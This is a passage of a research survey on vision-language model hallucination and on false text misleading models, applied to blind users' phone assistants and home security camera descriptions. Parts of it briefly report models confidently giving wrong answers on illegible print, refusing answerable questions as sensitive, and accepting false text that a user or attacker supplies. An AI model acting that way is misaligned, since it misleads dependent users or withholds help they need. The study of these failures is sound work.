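The hallucinated caption prevents 141 false alarms and causes 25 more missed melanomas. If a missed melanoma is more than 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm (141 ÷ 25), the more accurate system does more harm. *HIVE* reports only accuracy, so its results don't show whether this happened. In the paper's own example, an unsupported detail about blood vessels changed the answer from malignant to benign. The new answer was correct, but the same invented detail could make the model miss a cancer in another patient.

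A right answer can also follow from reasoning that contains an error. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, changed one detail in models' written reasoning about 100 short videos and had the models continue. When the first step named a wrong object, Keye-1.5-8B carried the error forward in 92% of cases, yet its accuracy was still 50%. The five models they tested explicitly corrected the false detail in fewer than 10% of cases. (Some driving models show a related mismatch, between what they write and the path they plan.)

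### Planting a sentence that is definitely false

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) avoided the labelling problem by using statements whose truth they had checked. They tested ten open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers supplied the first sentence of that reasoning and let the model continue, with the picture still available. For a photograph of a tennis player in black shorts, the false sentence was "The tennis player's shorts are blue."

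They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly both with no planted sentence and with a true one, so an error can't simply mean that the model couldn't make out the shorts. With a neutral opening sentence, average accuracy on these questions stayed at 94% to 96%, so adding a sentence did little damage in itself.

| Type of picture | Answers that followed the false sentence | Answers that were still right | Range across models for following it |
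|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes (GQA) | 46.0% | 49.8% | 12.8% to 78.8% |
| Charts | 19.8% | 69.1% | 1.0% to 49.8% |
| Maths problems shown as images | 14.3% | 77.6% | 0.0% to 38.0% |

Lyu and colleagues suggest that false numbers are easier to catch because they clash with printed values and lead to odd results, while blue shorts are as plausible as black ones. A model's earlier confidence in the right answer did little to help it recover. On scenes where it had given that answer a probability of at least 99%, it still recovered only 47.5% of the time on average.

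Both this study and *HIVE* use GQA, and their results are compatible. Lyu and colleagues always planted a falsehood about the very thing the question asked. A false detail in a general caption will often be irrelevant to the question. Suppose that 5% of captions contain a false detail that would decide the answer, and the model follows it 46% of the time. That costs 2.3 points of accuracy. If the extra detail in the other captions adds 4 points, average accuracy rises by 1.7, although the model still gets the answer wrong nearly half the time when the false detail matters. (The 5% and the 4 points are made up.)

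The 46% figure doesn't apply directly to captions in a prompt, because the effect of a false sentence depends on where it appears. When Lyu and colleagues moved the false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's prompt, Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery rate on scenes rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84% to 37%. A model that resists errors in its own reasoning may still accept them in text supplied by a user or an attacker.

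Drifting attention, which may explain misread signs, also doesn't seem to explain this failure. Models that gave the false answer still attended to the right object, and doubling the attention on the image changed recovery by less than 5 points in either direction. The models were much better at checking a sentence against other text than against a picture. When the researchers replaced the photograph with a written description of the scene that included the correct fact, average recovery rose from 50% to 86%.

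### False text in the prompt

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) put captions in the prompt, as in *HIVE*, but wrote them to support an answer known to be right or wrong. Correct captions raised the accuracy of open models, and wrong ones lowered it. Adding a disclaimer such as "But I might be wrong" reduced both effects. The models evidently responded at least partly to how confident the text sounded and did not reliably check it against the picture.

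Closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also lost accuracy, but not as much. In one case, a closed model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit the caption.

One sentence can greatly change how accurately a model reads a chest X-ray. For *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) paired 240 X-rays with notes that a radiologist had written or checked, and asked models to choose one of 12 findings. GPT-5.5 was right 30.4% of the time with the image alone, 70.8% with an accurate preliminary note and 10.8% with a misleading one. The accurate note came from the patient's actual report, so it largely revealed the answer. Across ten models, when misleading text turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer was the finding the text suggested 74.6% of the time. The models could not abstain, and GPT-5.5 got only about 73 X-rays right from the image alone, so the exact rates are less certain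 than the direction of the effect.

A strong visual impression can outweigh the text. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), Claude Sonnet usually agreed with a false statement about which of two sides was larger when shown control images, but followed the illusion when the illusion contradicted the statement.

There is less evidence on the newest models. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, but it adds X-rays rather than captions to clinical photographs. When the X-ray didn't match the photograph, the models generally reported more findings that weren't there.

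### Getting the model to look again

If the picture is still in the context, an obvious remedy is to tell the model to check it. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six-turn conversations in which the user introduces a falsehood at the third turn. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 67.95% at the first turn to 49.35% at the fifth, then rose to 77.80% at the sixth, when the user asked it to look closely at the image again. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 62.25% to 10.60%, then rose to 74.40%, while Kimi K2.5 scored about 65% at both the first and fifth turns. The question is different at each turn, so differences in difficulty probably explain some of these changes. By asking the model to look again, the user also hints that something is wrong, which a real user who believes the false description has no reason to do.

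A system could add the reminder automatically. Lyu and colleagues tested this by adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the planted sentence. Recovery on everyday scenes improved for all ten models, by 2.0 to 15.1 points, but Qwen3.6-35B's recovery on charts fell by 14.5 points. When the planted sentence was true, the reminder also cut that model's accuracy on charts from 100% to 79.6%, because it began to treat correct steps as doubtful.

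Removing the earlier text may work better than disputing it. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) swapped the picture partway through a model's reasoning and tested whether the model took the new one into account. Models did steadily worse as the researchers kept more of the old reasoning, and the decline was sharpest in models trained to reason at length.

Training helped the models more than reminders did. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on examples whose reasoning checks a false sentence against the picture and corrects it. InternVL3.5-8B's recovery rate rose from 61.1% to 88.4%, compared with 69.6% after training on the same questions with true sentences. MiMo-VL-7B's rose from 70.3% to 85.2%, while the comparison training lowered it to 58.8%. Both models still answered more than 93% of the questions correctly when the planted sentence was true. The improvement also held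 for false sentences that began "Looking at the image", which the training examples never used, although the test questions came from the same three kinds of picture as the training examples.

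## Blind people's phone assistants

To find out what a can contains, a blind person photographs it with a phone, listens to a description, and asks about anything the description left out. Usually the person can't check the answer by looking at the photo.

*Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes Be My AI, released in September 2023, as the first public app to use a large VLM specifically to assist blind people. Its parent service, Be My Eyes, also connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. Be My Eyes (2026) reports one million blind and low-vision users and ten million volunteers across the whole service, not just the AI. Two other apps, Envision and Microsoft's Seeing AI, have added VLMs. Many people also use general-purpose tools. Of 86 blind and low-vision Americans surveyed for *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026),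 77% used Be My AI to identify products, 70% used Seeing AI, 38% used ChatGPT and 29% used Meta's camera glasses.

Xie and colleagues interviewed 14 users of Be My AI. One used it to find his dropped earphones on the floor between his feet and to pick a tie that went with his shirt, and another used it to check what her dog was doing on walks. In an example from social media, a user photographed eggs in a frying pan and asked whether any shell had fallen in.

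The alternative to the app is often another person, which has its own drawbacks. One interviewee valued being able to work out what was in a picture independently. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 56% said they would mostly or always choose AI over a human when personal privacy mattered most, for example because they would be embarrassed to discuss the item with a stranger. When the concern was what happens to their data, 47% leaned towards a human. The apps gave 28% of respondents what they needed within a minute, but 48% said it took two to four minutes, mostly because it was hard to take a usable photo.

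### Two weeks of questions

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app modelled on Seeing AI and running on GPT-4o. Each person used it for two weeks between October and December 2024. The app described each photo in one sentence and then took questions. The model received the photo and the whole conversation so far with every question. The researchers collected 551 diary entries, and participants asked 626 questions across 375 of them.

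The first descriptions rarely contained hallucinations. The researchers gave a description 3 points if everything in it was supported by the photo, 2 if it contained one hallucination and 1 if it contained more. The average was 2.9, and 92% of descriptions got full marks. But the scale doesn't penalise omissions, so a model that writes only one sentence can score well by describing only what is obvious.

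The app did much worse at answering questions, which require a particular detail. The researchers judged that 549 of the 626 questions could be answered from the photo, and graded the replies to those.

| Reply | Questions | Share of 549 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 57% |
| Correct but incomplete | 35 | 6% |
| Partly false | 43 | 8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14% |
| Declined | 59 | 11% |
| Off the point, or a technical failure | 22 | 4% |

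The app gave false information in 122 replies, or 22.2% of the answerable questions. Among the 468 questions it answered, the rate was 26%.

Questions about text and graphics were the most common and had the worst results. The app gave false information on 54 of the 156 (34.6%) and declined to answer 28. Excluding declined questions and failures, 46% of its answers were at least partly false. By comparison, it correctly answered 77% of questions about visual features, such as the colour of a shirt. The errors in text included wrong addresses, cooking times and medicine doses, such as 200 mg instead of 100 mg. A language prior can lead the model to misread unclear print as something familiar, and the listener has no reason to doubt a familiar dose.

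Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is partly to blame, since raters may prefer an answer that sounds helpful to one that admits uncertainty. They didn't test this.

### Trust and what it was based on

Participants rated their trust in 446 of the entries, and the average was 3.76 out of 5, where 3 means "somewhat trustworthy" and 4 means "trustworthy". Only 26 entries got a 1 or a 2, typically from people who noticed a mistake immediately. When one participant asked whether a cheese had any blue mould on it, the app answered that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see some.

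The average trust rating of 3.76 can't be compared directly with the 22.2% figure to show that people trust the app too much. Users rated their trust in a whole entry, and about a third of all entries had no questions, only a description that was probably accurate. The researchers break the ratings down by the user's goal and location, but not by whether the answers were true, so the average doesn't show how much people trusted the false answers.

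How the ratings came about is better evidence. If people lower their trust mainly when they catch an error, errors they miss leave it intact or even raise it. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking the app because its answers kept turning out to be right. That is a sensible way to decide what to trust, but it works only if the user also finds out when answers are wrong.

Some of the higher trust is deserved. In an earlier diary study by the same team, of an app with an older captioning model, descriptions scored an average of 1.96 out of 3 and trust averaged 2.43 out of 4. The newer app's trust rating would be 3.07 on that four-point scale. Participants in the newer study were experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the AI alone, so beginners without that warning might have trusted it more.

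### What a bad photo does

Garg and colleagues sorted their results by photo quality, which the diary study did not do. They used 1,859 pictures of household products from VizWiz, a collection of photos taken by blind people. Of these, 729 had no faults and 1,130 were blurred, badly framed, rotated or otherwise flawed. The researchers kept a photo only if they could identify the product themselves, so a sighted helper could have named every product.

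Four VLMs described each photo. A caption counted as correct only if it included the type of product, the brand and the variety, without an error that changed the meaning. "Campbell's soup" would fail for a can of chicken corn chowder. Four researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand, without knowing which model had written each one.

| Fault in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
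|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Any two or more faults | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Any fault | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

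Blur reduced caption accuracy the most overall. In a statistical model covering all four VLMs, it cut the odds of a correct caption (the number of correct captions per incorrect one) by 88%, compared with 84.5% for bad framing and 79.5% for rotation. GPT-4.1 wrote 65 correct captions for each incorrect one on clean photos, but only 3.6 on photos whose only fault was blur. Rotation was the worst fault for Molmo, however, and framing was the worst for Gemini. A second fault usually lowered accuracy further, though by less than the first.

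The shape of the package mattered much less than the survey respondents' complaints would suggest. They described turning cans repeatedly to piece the label together, and one said that AI wouldn't read all the instructions on eye-drop bottles. But on clean photos, GPT-4.1 was right about 98.8% of products with rounded labels and 98.3% of those with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text. Text panels, such as nutrition tables, cut the odds of success by 43.5% across the four models, though most of the visible drop came from Molmo. In badly framed photos, a panel could help by giving the model clues when the logo was out of view. Three of the models seemed to do badly on products with both a rounded label and a text panel, but only nine of the clean photos had both.

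The test and the complaints concern different tasks. A model can recognise a bottle of eye drops from a logo and a few large words, but to read the instructions it has to make out every line of small print around the curve. Garg and colleagues left out ingredient lists and expiry dates, which users want, because they couldn't label them reliably in the photos. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Seeing AI and a wearable reader called OrCam read 100% of the words in printed material such as magazines but only 13% on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

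GPT-4.1's failures on faulty photos include omissions as well as inventions, because the study counts a caption as incorrect whether it leaves out a flavour or names the wrong product. The prompt also told the models to avoid vague language, which probably encouraged them to guess. When shown a blurred can of kidney beans, only GPT-4.1 identified it correctly. Gemini described sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama described tomato soup and Molmo described turkey chili.

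### How users catch mistakes

Blind users have ways to check descriptions without sight. When Be My AI reported an object behind one woman interviewed by Xie and colleagues, she investigated, found nothing, and then asked someone, who confirmed it. Another interviewee knew her home well enough to dismiss objects that the app reported next to her dogs. Touch, smell, hearing and memory work well for catching errors like these, which conflict with something the person already knows.

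Phone assistants work badly when they mistake one item for another that comes in an identical container. An app told one of Garg and colleagues' respondents, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, that a can of pears was a can of peaches. That mistake was harmless, but she could not have detected the opposite one by touch. Other respondents got the wrong names for medicines. One became suspicious and called the pharmacy because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, but had already acted on the wrong name by then.

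Omissions, the error respondents encountered most often, are even harder to detect. An app would identify a lipstick but not its colour, or report "beans" without the kind. Users can notice these omissions because they know what is missing, but someone who doesn't know that a package carries an allergy warning has no reason to ask for it.

More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never had a sighted person verify what the AI told them about a product. In an earlier study that Garg and colleagues cite, blind participants caught only half of the mistakes that an object recogniser made about common foods, even though they could try again. The aids that help sighted people judge a model may not help blind people. *Beyond Being Accurate*, a 2026 paper on descriptions for blind people who make 3D models, points out that heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced an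 answer, are themselves visual.

Asking a second VLM is easy, but it can fail because, as discussed earlier, models share mistakes. One photo in the product set showed a 12-pack of Sprite Zero with the brand name cut off. Gemini, Llama and Molmo all identified it as Pepsi Zero, and GPT-4.1 chose Dr Pepper. A user who checked Gemini's answer against Llama's would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

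Information that doesn't depend on how a photo looks is safer to rely on. Some respondents use ScriptTalk, which reads prescription information from a radio tag on the container. A barcode also identifies a product exactly, but the camera has to find it first, a search one respondent called "a game of hot and cold". For safety, 53% of those surveyed leaned towards human help, but 45% said they would mostly or always use AI to read a medicine label, despite warnings in several of the apps.

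### When the model should decline

A blind user can't see that a photo is blurred, so the most direct remedy is for the model to decline to answer when the image shows too little, and preferably to explain how to take a better photo.

Declining costs something too. Suppose an app running GPT-4.1 had declined all 1,130 faulty photos in the product test. It would have prevented 284 incorrect captions and thrown away 846 correct ones, about three good answers lost for every bad one avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, b the benefit of a right answer and c the harm of a wrong one. If declining itself costs nothing, the app should decline when

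(1 − p) × c > p × b, which is the same as p < c / (b + c)

A wrong answer about soup might do about as much harm as a right one does good, so the app should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer about medicine is 99 times as harmful as a right one is useful, the app should answer only when it is at least 99% likely to be right. These ratios are illustrative. When the app declines to answer, the user also has to take another photo and may lose several minutes, which is a reason to answer a little more often.

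The rule requires a model that can distinguish a 60% guess from a 99% certainty. GPT-4o showed little sign of this in the diary study. The researchers considered all 59 of the refused questions counted above answerable, and most of the refusals on text occurred because the model treated the content as sensitive. It declined to read details from one participant's envelope, but read another participant a letter about his salary in full. When text was illegible, however, it tended to answer confidently. The app's 11% refusal rate is therefore not evidence of caution about what it could see.

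In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models decline to answer when a video doesn't contain the answer. They wrote 882 questions about 98 videos filmed by blind and low-vision people. A third asked about appearance, a third about position, and a third about things the video didn't show, such as the writing on a parcel when no writing was visible. For the last third, the reference answer was always that the video didn't contain enough information. Another language model graded the replies, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100.

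Seven small open models scored between 7.7 and 17.7 on the unanswerable questions, which test whether a model declines to answer. LLaVA-Video had the lowest score on these but the highest, 78.2, on questions about appearance.

Some of the scores may be too harsh. The instructions for writing the unanswerable questions include "Is there an X in the image?" If the video shows no X, "no" is a reasonable reply, but the reference answer is still that there isn't enough information.

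The researchers then told the models to reply "Not enough information" when necessary. All of them improved on the unanswerable questions, but most still scored 50 or less. Two, MiniCPM-V-2.6 and Phi-3.5-Vision, improved greatly but also began to decline questions they could have answered, so the instruction had not made them much better at judging when to decline.

Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, reports that Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, thinks the hardest questions get the most confident answers. This is his informed impression, since the benchmark scored the models' answers but not how confident they sounded.

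### Better ways to decline

The error rates above all come from older models, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes, at least on clear photos. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have several successors, including the GPT-5 series, and newer Gemini models have replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) already covers GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The seven video models date from 2024.

Newer open models still differ widely in whether they decline to answer when they have no image. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) includes a test of this, which is equivalent to a phone's camera failing. Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B refused none of the 1,300 questions. Gemma-4-31B refused 593 of the 600 questions about consistency or spatial relations, but only 21 of the 700 about counting.

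Vision-language models have more trouble with partial evidence than with no evidence. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions, some of them unanswerable because one object hid another. No model exceeded 55% on both precision and recall when declining to answer. Some models refused many answerable questions, while others answered most of the unanswerable ones.

The wording of the option to decline can affect how often a model uses it. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), a two-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 85% of questions about images obscured by thick fog when the option was "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", but 53% when it was "I don't know". The wording made almost no difference for two of the other four models. Another, Smol-2.2B, chose the longer option for 96% of questions about clear images, which would make it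 useless as an assistant.

Part of the problem may be that models register doubt but don't express it. *TRAPSBench* (2026) found, using synthetic videos of physical events, that models encode the need to abstain internally but don't express it in their answers. If so, developers could try to bring out this existing signal. *Dr. No* (2026) takes a similar approach, adjusting a model's internal features while it answers. LLaVA 1.6 rarely declined to answer without help, and on all three sets of questions this adjustment worked better than instructing the model to abstain. The gains were largest when the question didn't fit the picture or none of the offered answers did. A question about a blurred medicine label is different because it does fit the picture.

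When an app correctly refuses to identify something in a photo, a blind user also needs to know how to take a better one. Be My AI told one of Xie and colleagues' interviewees that her picture was blurry and asked her to put the label in the frame, but she didn't know how. One of the survey respondents said, "you have to tell someone how to fix it". A small correction can be enough. All four models in the product test failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, when half of the "M" was out of frame. Three of the four identified it in a second photo, which was still blurred and sideways but showed the whole letter. An app that could ask the user to move the phone slightly to one side would be able to answer instead of refusing.

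*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests, among other skills, whether a model notices that the camera view has become unreliable and tells the user to adjust it. Of its 761 videos, 530 came from visually impaired people, and trained annotators staged the rest. The models struggled most when they had to warn of steps or obstacles without being asked and stay silent otherwise.

A missed warning during live video can be more serious than a wrong caption on a photo of a can, because the user may step forward before they can ask someone else. In *I Can See Forever!*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a person with a cane climb stairs while a model gave spoken guidance. GPT-4o succeeded in all of the English trials and 92% of the Chinese ones, but visually impaired volunteers who tried the models still worried about their accuracy on stairs.

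## Home security cameras that write descriptions

Unlike a blind person with a phone, the owner of a home camera can usually check a description by watching the clip. But companies sell the descriptions as a way to avoid watching clips. In *Gemini for Home*, its October 2025 announcement, Google said that alerts such as "person detected" had left owners to work out what was going on. A VLM would now tell them, for example, that a USPS driver was leaving a package on the porch.

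Other camera makers offer something similar. Prospero (2026), in *Apple Intelligence security camera features just seriously undercut Ring and Google*, reports that Apple's descriptive alerts now match Ring's and Google's at a lower price. Morgan (2026), in *Arlo's new AI detection feature recognises break-ins and fires*, reports that Arlo's cameras can recognise both. Google's help documents are detailed enough to trace one description from the clip to everything that depends on it.

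### Where a description goes

The camera starts recording an event when it detects motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle. The owner may first get a plain "Person seen" notification, which the system later replaces with something like "Person rides bike outside". Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* lists the places where the model's account of the event can then turn up. Suppose the model takes the family dog for a deer:

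| Feature | What the owner gets | Effect of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Event description | A short and a long account of each clip | The clip has the wrong label |
| Notification | The short account, on the phone | The owner reads that there is a deer in the house |
| Home Brief | A summary of the day, every evening | The deer becomes one of the day's events |
| Ask Home | Clips that match a typed or spoken question | A search for the dog may miss the clip |
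| Automation | An action when a camera sees a chosen event | A rule about the dog doesn't run, and a rule about wild animals does |

If an owner turns off the AI features for one camera, Home Brief leaves out that camera's activity, and automations of this kind work only with AI descriptions switched on. The help documents don't explain whether Home Brief and the automations reuse the written description or run a model on the clip again. Reusing the description would copy every mistake in it. Running a model again might correct some mistakes, but it could also produce conflicting descriptions, such as a deer in the notification and a dog in the evening summary.

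Since November 2026, descriptions can include sounds such as breaking glass, screaming and gunshots. The system adds a sound only when something else has already triggered a recording (Sharma, 2026, *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*). If a burglar breaks a window out of view and nothing moves in front of the camera, no description will include the sound.

### Automations that start with a description

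On May 27, 2026, Google began letting owners describe an event in ordinary words and choose what their other devices should do when a camera sees it. Examples in the release notes from Google (2026) include "Raccoon near trash bin", "Car door left open" and "Luke gets out of car", which also needs face recognition. Google advises owners to describe only things the camera can see clearly, and to write "person" or "someone" unless they have set up recognition for a particular face.

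Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions and actions* describes an automation as a starter that begins it, optional conditions that restrict it, and the actions that follow. The possible actions include turning on lights, opening blinds, broadcasting a message through the speakers, locking a door and turning a camera off. Unlocking a door isn't on the list, so a mistaken description can't trigger an automation that unlocks the door for a stranger. Turning a camera off could still do harm. If an owner has the hall camera switch off when Luke comes home, and the system mistakes a stranger for Luke, the camera stops recording just as the stranger arrives.

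Conditions can provide a second source of evidence. An owner could require an occupancy sensor to detect someone in the family room before a "person in family room" automation runs, so that a false description alone would not be enough to run it. A door sensor can't be used this way, because Google lists a door opening only as a starter, not as a condition.

Google warns on its support site that these camera triggers may take a minute or so to work, and that owners shouldn't rely on them for anything urgent or "for any safety and security purposes". With its tool for writing automation scripts, Google also warns that automations in general are for convenience only, and that nobody should create one that could injure someone by failing to start or stop. Google adds that lighting, weather and camera position affect how reliably a camera detects people, faces, packages and animals.

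A minute is long enough for someone to take a package and leave, so the delay alone makes the triggers a poor alarm. But these are security cameras, and the warnings are in help documents. The launch announcement recommended video search for "getting critical information fast" and gave the example of asking whether the car door was open. An owner who trusts the search could easily set up an automation for the same event without reading the warnings.

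### What reviewers saw at home

Reviewers tried the descriptions in their own homes soon after the launch. One at Ars Technica got an alert about a deer in the family room when the camera showed a dog, and others about people in an empty room. In *Gemini for home google nest camera hands on*, Tuohy of The Verge had the cameras monitor her family for 72 hours. Many of the alerts were mundane ("R unpacking items from a box"), but the system also called a shotgun a garden tool and failed to mention knives. A third reviewer found few errors. Each trial covered a single household, so these reviews show which errors can happen but not how often.

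At least two things could explain why the model described the shotgun as a garden tool. Its language prior may have favoured a garden tool because people carry them around a home more often than guns. Or training may have discouraged the model from mentioning weapons. One example can't distinguish between the two. The list of sounds now includes gunshots, so Google doesn't avoid mentioning firearms entirely, at least not any more.

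Google has made several changes since then. In April 2026 it announced that it had made the descriptions more accurate and easier to read at a glance. In June it added Pet Memory, which lets owners tell the system each pet's name and type, partly to reduce misidentifications. That should help with the deer, since a system told about the dog should be more likely to recognise it in the family room. It could also cause mistakes, such as labelling a neighbour's dog "Fido". In November, according to Sharma, Google made the boundaries of Activity Zones more precise on its newest wired cameras. Owners mark these zones to choose which parts of the view can trigger alerts. Better zones prevent alerts about passing cars, but they don't stop the model from misidentifying an object inside the zone. *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026) also announced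 faster Gemini performance.

### Invented people and missing weapons

A false alert about a person in the family room frightens the owner and wastes a minute. After a dozen such alerts, the owner may stop opening them and miss one about a real intruder.

If a description misses a weapon, it can do harm the first time it happens. An owner who reads "person carrying a garden tool" has no reason to open the clip. The old alert, "person detected", gave so little information that a worried owner would have looked. A detailed but wrong description can therefore be worse than a vague but correct one, because the owner no longer makes the check that would have caught the mistake.

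Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error on home video before Google's launch, in *SmartHome-Bench*. They collected 1,203 home-camera videos from public sources such as YouTube and labelled each as normal or abnormal. The abnormal label covered much more than crime. It also applied to a bear in the garden, an elderly person's fall, a cat left alone outdoors, and any video that annotators couldn't agree on. The researchers then asked six models, with no further guidance, whether each video showed something abnormal.

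The first four rows below follow from the published percentages. The last two apply the same rates to an imaginary home whose camera records 1,000 events, 5 of them abnormal.

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal videos found, out of 649 | 167 | 528 |
| Abnormal videos missed | 482 | 121 |
| False alarms, out of 554 normal videos | 31 | 230 |
| Accuracy | 57.4% | 70.8% |
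| Imaginary home: abnormal events found, out of 5 | about 1 | about 4 |
| Imaginary home: false alarms, out of 995 normal events | about 56 | about 413 |

On the benchmark, about 70% of Claude's alerts were correct. In the imaginary home, only 1% would be, because there are so many more normal events that could trigger false alarms. Gemini would raise far fewer false alarms but miss nearly every abnormal event. The real figures would probably be better, since most home camera footage is duller and easier to judge than YouTube videos. The models are also old, but abnormal events are still rare.

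The wording of the prompt changed the balance between missed events and false alarms. When Zhao and colleagues added definitions of an anomaly and had the models describe the video and reason about it before answering, Gemini 1.5 Pro found 64% of the abnormal videos, up from 26%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 60%, down from 81%, though a larger share of its alerts were correct. The researchers improved the results further by turning their list of normal and abnormal events into short rules and asking the model to reconsider its first answer using those rules. A camera company can change its prompt or model at any time, and an owner who has learned how far to trust the alerts has no easy way to notice that the camera now misses more events or raises more false alarms.

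### From doubtful clips to one story

Home Brief condenses a day of recordings into a short text, so even a low error rate per clip matters. If each clip has a probability p of a wrong detail, and the errors are independent, the chance that a day with n clips contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each clip's description independently has a 2% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in 40 clips is 55% (the 2% and the 40 are made up). The summary leaves out most details, so many of these errors will disappear. But a summary should keep unusual events, and a deer reported by mistake is more unusual than a real dog.

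A summary also joins clips together. Suppose three clips show a man arriving, a man unpacking a box and a man leaving, and in each clip there is a 70% chance that the man is Luke. If the three identifications are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.7³, or 34%. The summary "Luke came home, unpacked a box and went out again" leaves out this uncertainty. It reads as one observation, and each part makes the others more believable. The identifications would probably not be independent, though, because the same poor light or the same jacket could mislead the system every time, producing a consistent but false story.

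If the model writes the summary from earlier descriptions, any errors in them are also in its context, and models often follow false text even when they are given the picture. Tuohy's Home Brief for Halloween included her daughter, who had not been there. A parent would spot that at once, but the same mistake about a cleaner or a teenager's friend might go unnoticed, particularly if the owner was away all day and relied on the summary.

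Google attaches relevant clips to the brief, so an owner can check the events it mentions, but the brief has no clips of events it leaves out.

Search has the same weakness. Google tells owners that they can search for events "based on their descriptions". If the stored description mentions a garden tool, a search for "gun" may return nothing, and the owner may take that as evidence that there was no gun. Names are another possible source of error. Since May 2026, an owner can save the nanny's name as Alice and then ask when the nanny came home. The system looks for a face tagged "Alice", so a false match can give the owner false information about an employee's working hours. Captions also leave out names when several people are in view, while a search for a familiar face returns every event in which the system detected that face, whoever else was there, so the two can give different impressions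 of who was at home.

When someone asks about the current scene, such as whether the garbage cans are out front, Gemini checks the live view from the doorbell camera. Old descriptions therefore don't affect the answer, but the model can still misread the live image.

### How well current models read home video

Wyze, another maker of home cameras, published the most recent measurements in October 2026. In *OpenHome*, Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,254 four-option multiple-choice questions about 1,118 clips that owners had posted on the company's forum. Nearly half of the questions are about night footage. The researchers used the owners' descriptions of their clips to help draft the questions, but didn't assume the descriptions were correct, because someone who writes "a thief on my porch" may be guessing at the person's intent.

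Gemini 4 Argon did best of the 32 models, with 81.2% correct. Its results varied a good deal by task:

| Task | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed during the clip | 92.4% | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| What kind of person, animal or vehicle it shows | 78.5% | 72.8% | 52.8% |
| How many there are | 66.1% | 61.6% | 33.1% |
| What happened first | 65.7% | 56.8% | 38.1% |
| What the subject was trying to do | 87.2% | 84.5% | 51.3% |
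| What the owner should do | 89.5% | 86.5% | 55.0% |

Random guessing gives 25%, so these figures somewhat overstate the models' ability. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. For Gemini 4 Argon, this gives a k of about 71% for recognising the subject and 55% for counting. The best model still makes errors like mistaking a dog for a deer on difficult footage.

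The test is harder than a typical day's recordings because Wang and colleagues chose clips with difficult conditions and made each wrong option differ from the right one in a single detail. They also gave the models only one frame per second, reduced to about 596 by 335 pixels, and set reasoning to the minimum each model allowed. A camera company could use better settings. The test is also easier than the product in one way, because a question about how many people are on the porch directs the model to them, while a model writing a description has to select what to mention. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure omissions such as the missing knives.

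Oddly, the leading models do better on questions about what the owner should do than on questions about what the clip shows. They may infer the event from partial evidence, as people do, and some of these questions may also be answerable from their wording. The researchers put every question to three models without the video and dropped it only if all three still answered correctly after two rounds of rewriting, so questions that one or two could answer remained. They report that always choosing the same letter scores at most 26.9%, which rules out that shortcut, but they don't report how the 32 models do without the video.

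Google's Flash models, its faster and cheaper line, improved quickly, from 50.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 62.3% (3.5) and 70.4% (3.8), so the cameras are probably better now than when they were reviewed at launch. How much better depends on which model writes the descriptions. Google named Gemini 3.1 as the model behind its voice assistant in May 2026, but the cameras may use a different one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 55.2%, 26 points below Gemini 4 Argon, and a company that has to describe every clip from every customer's camera has an obvious reason to prefer a cheap model.

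### Descriptions in a monitored alarm service

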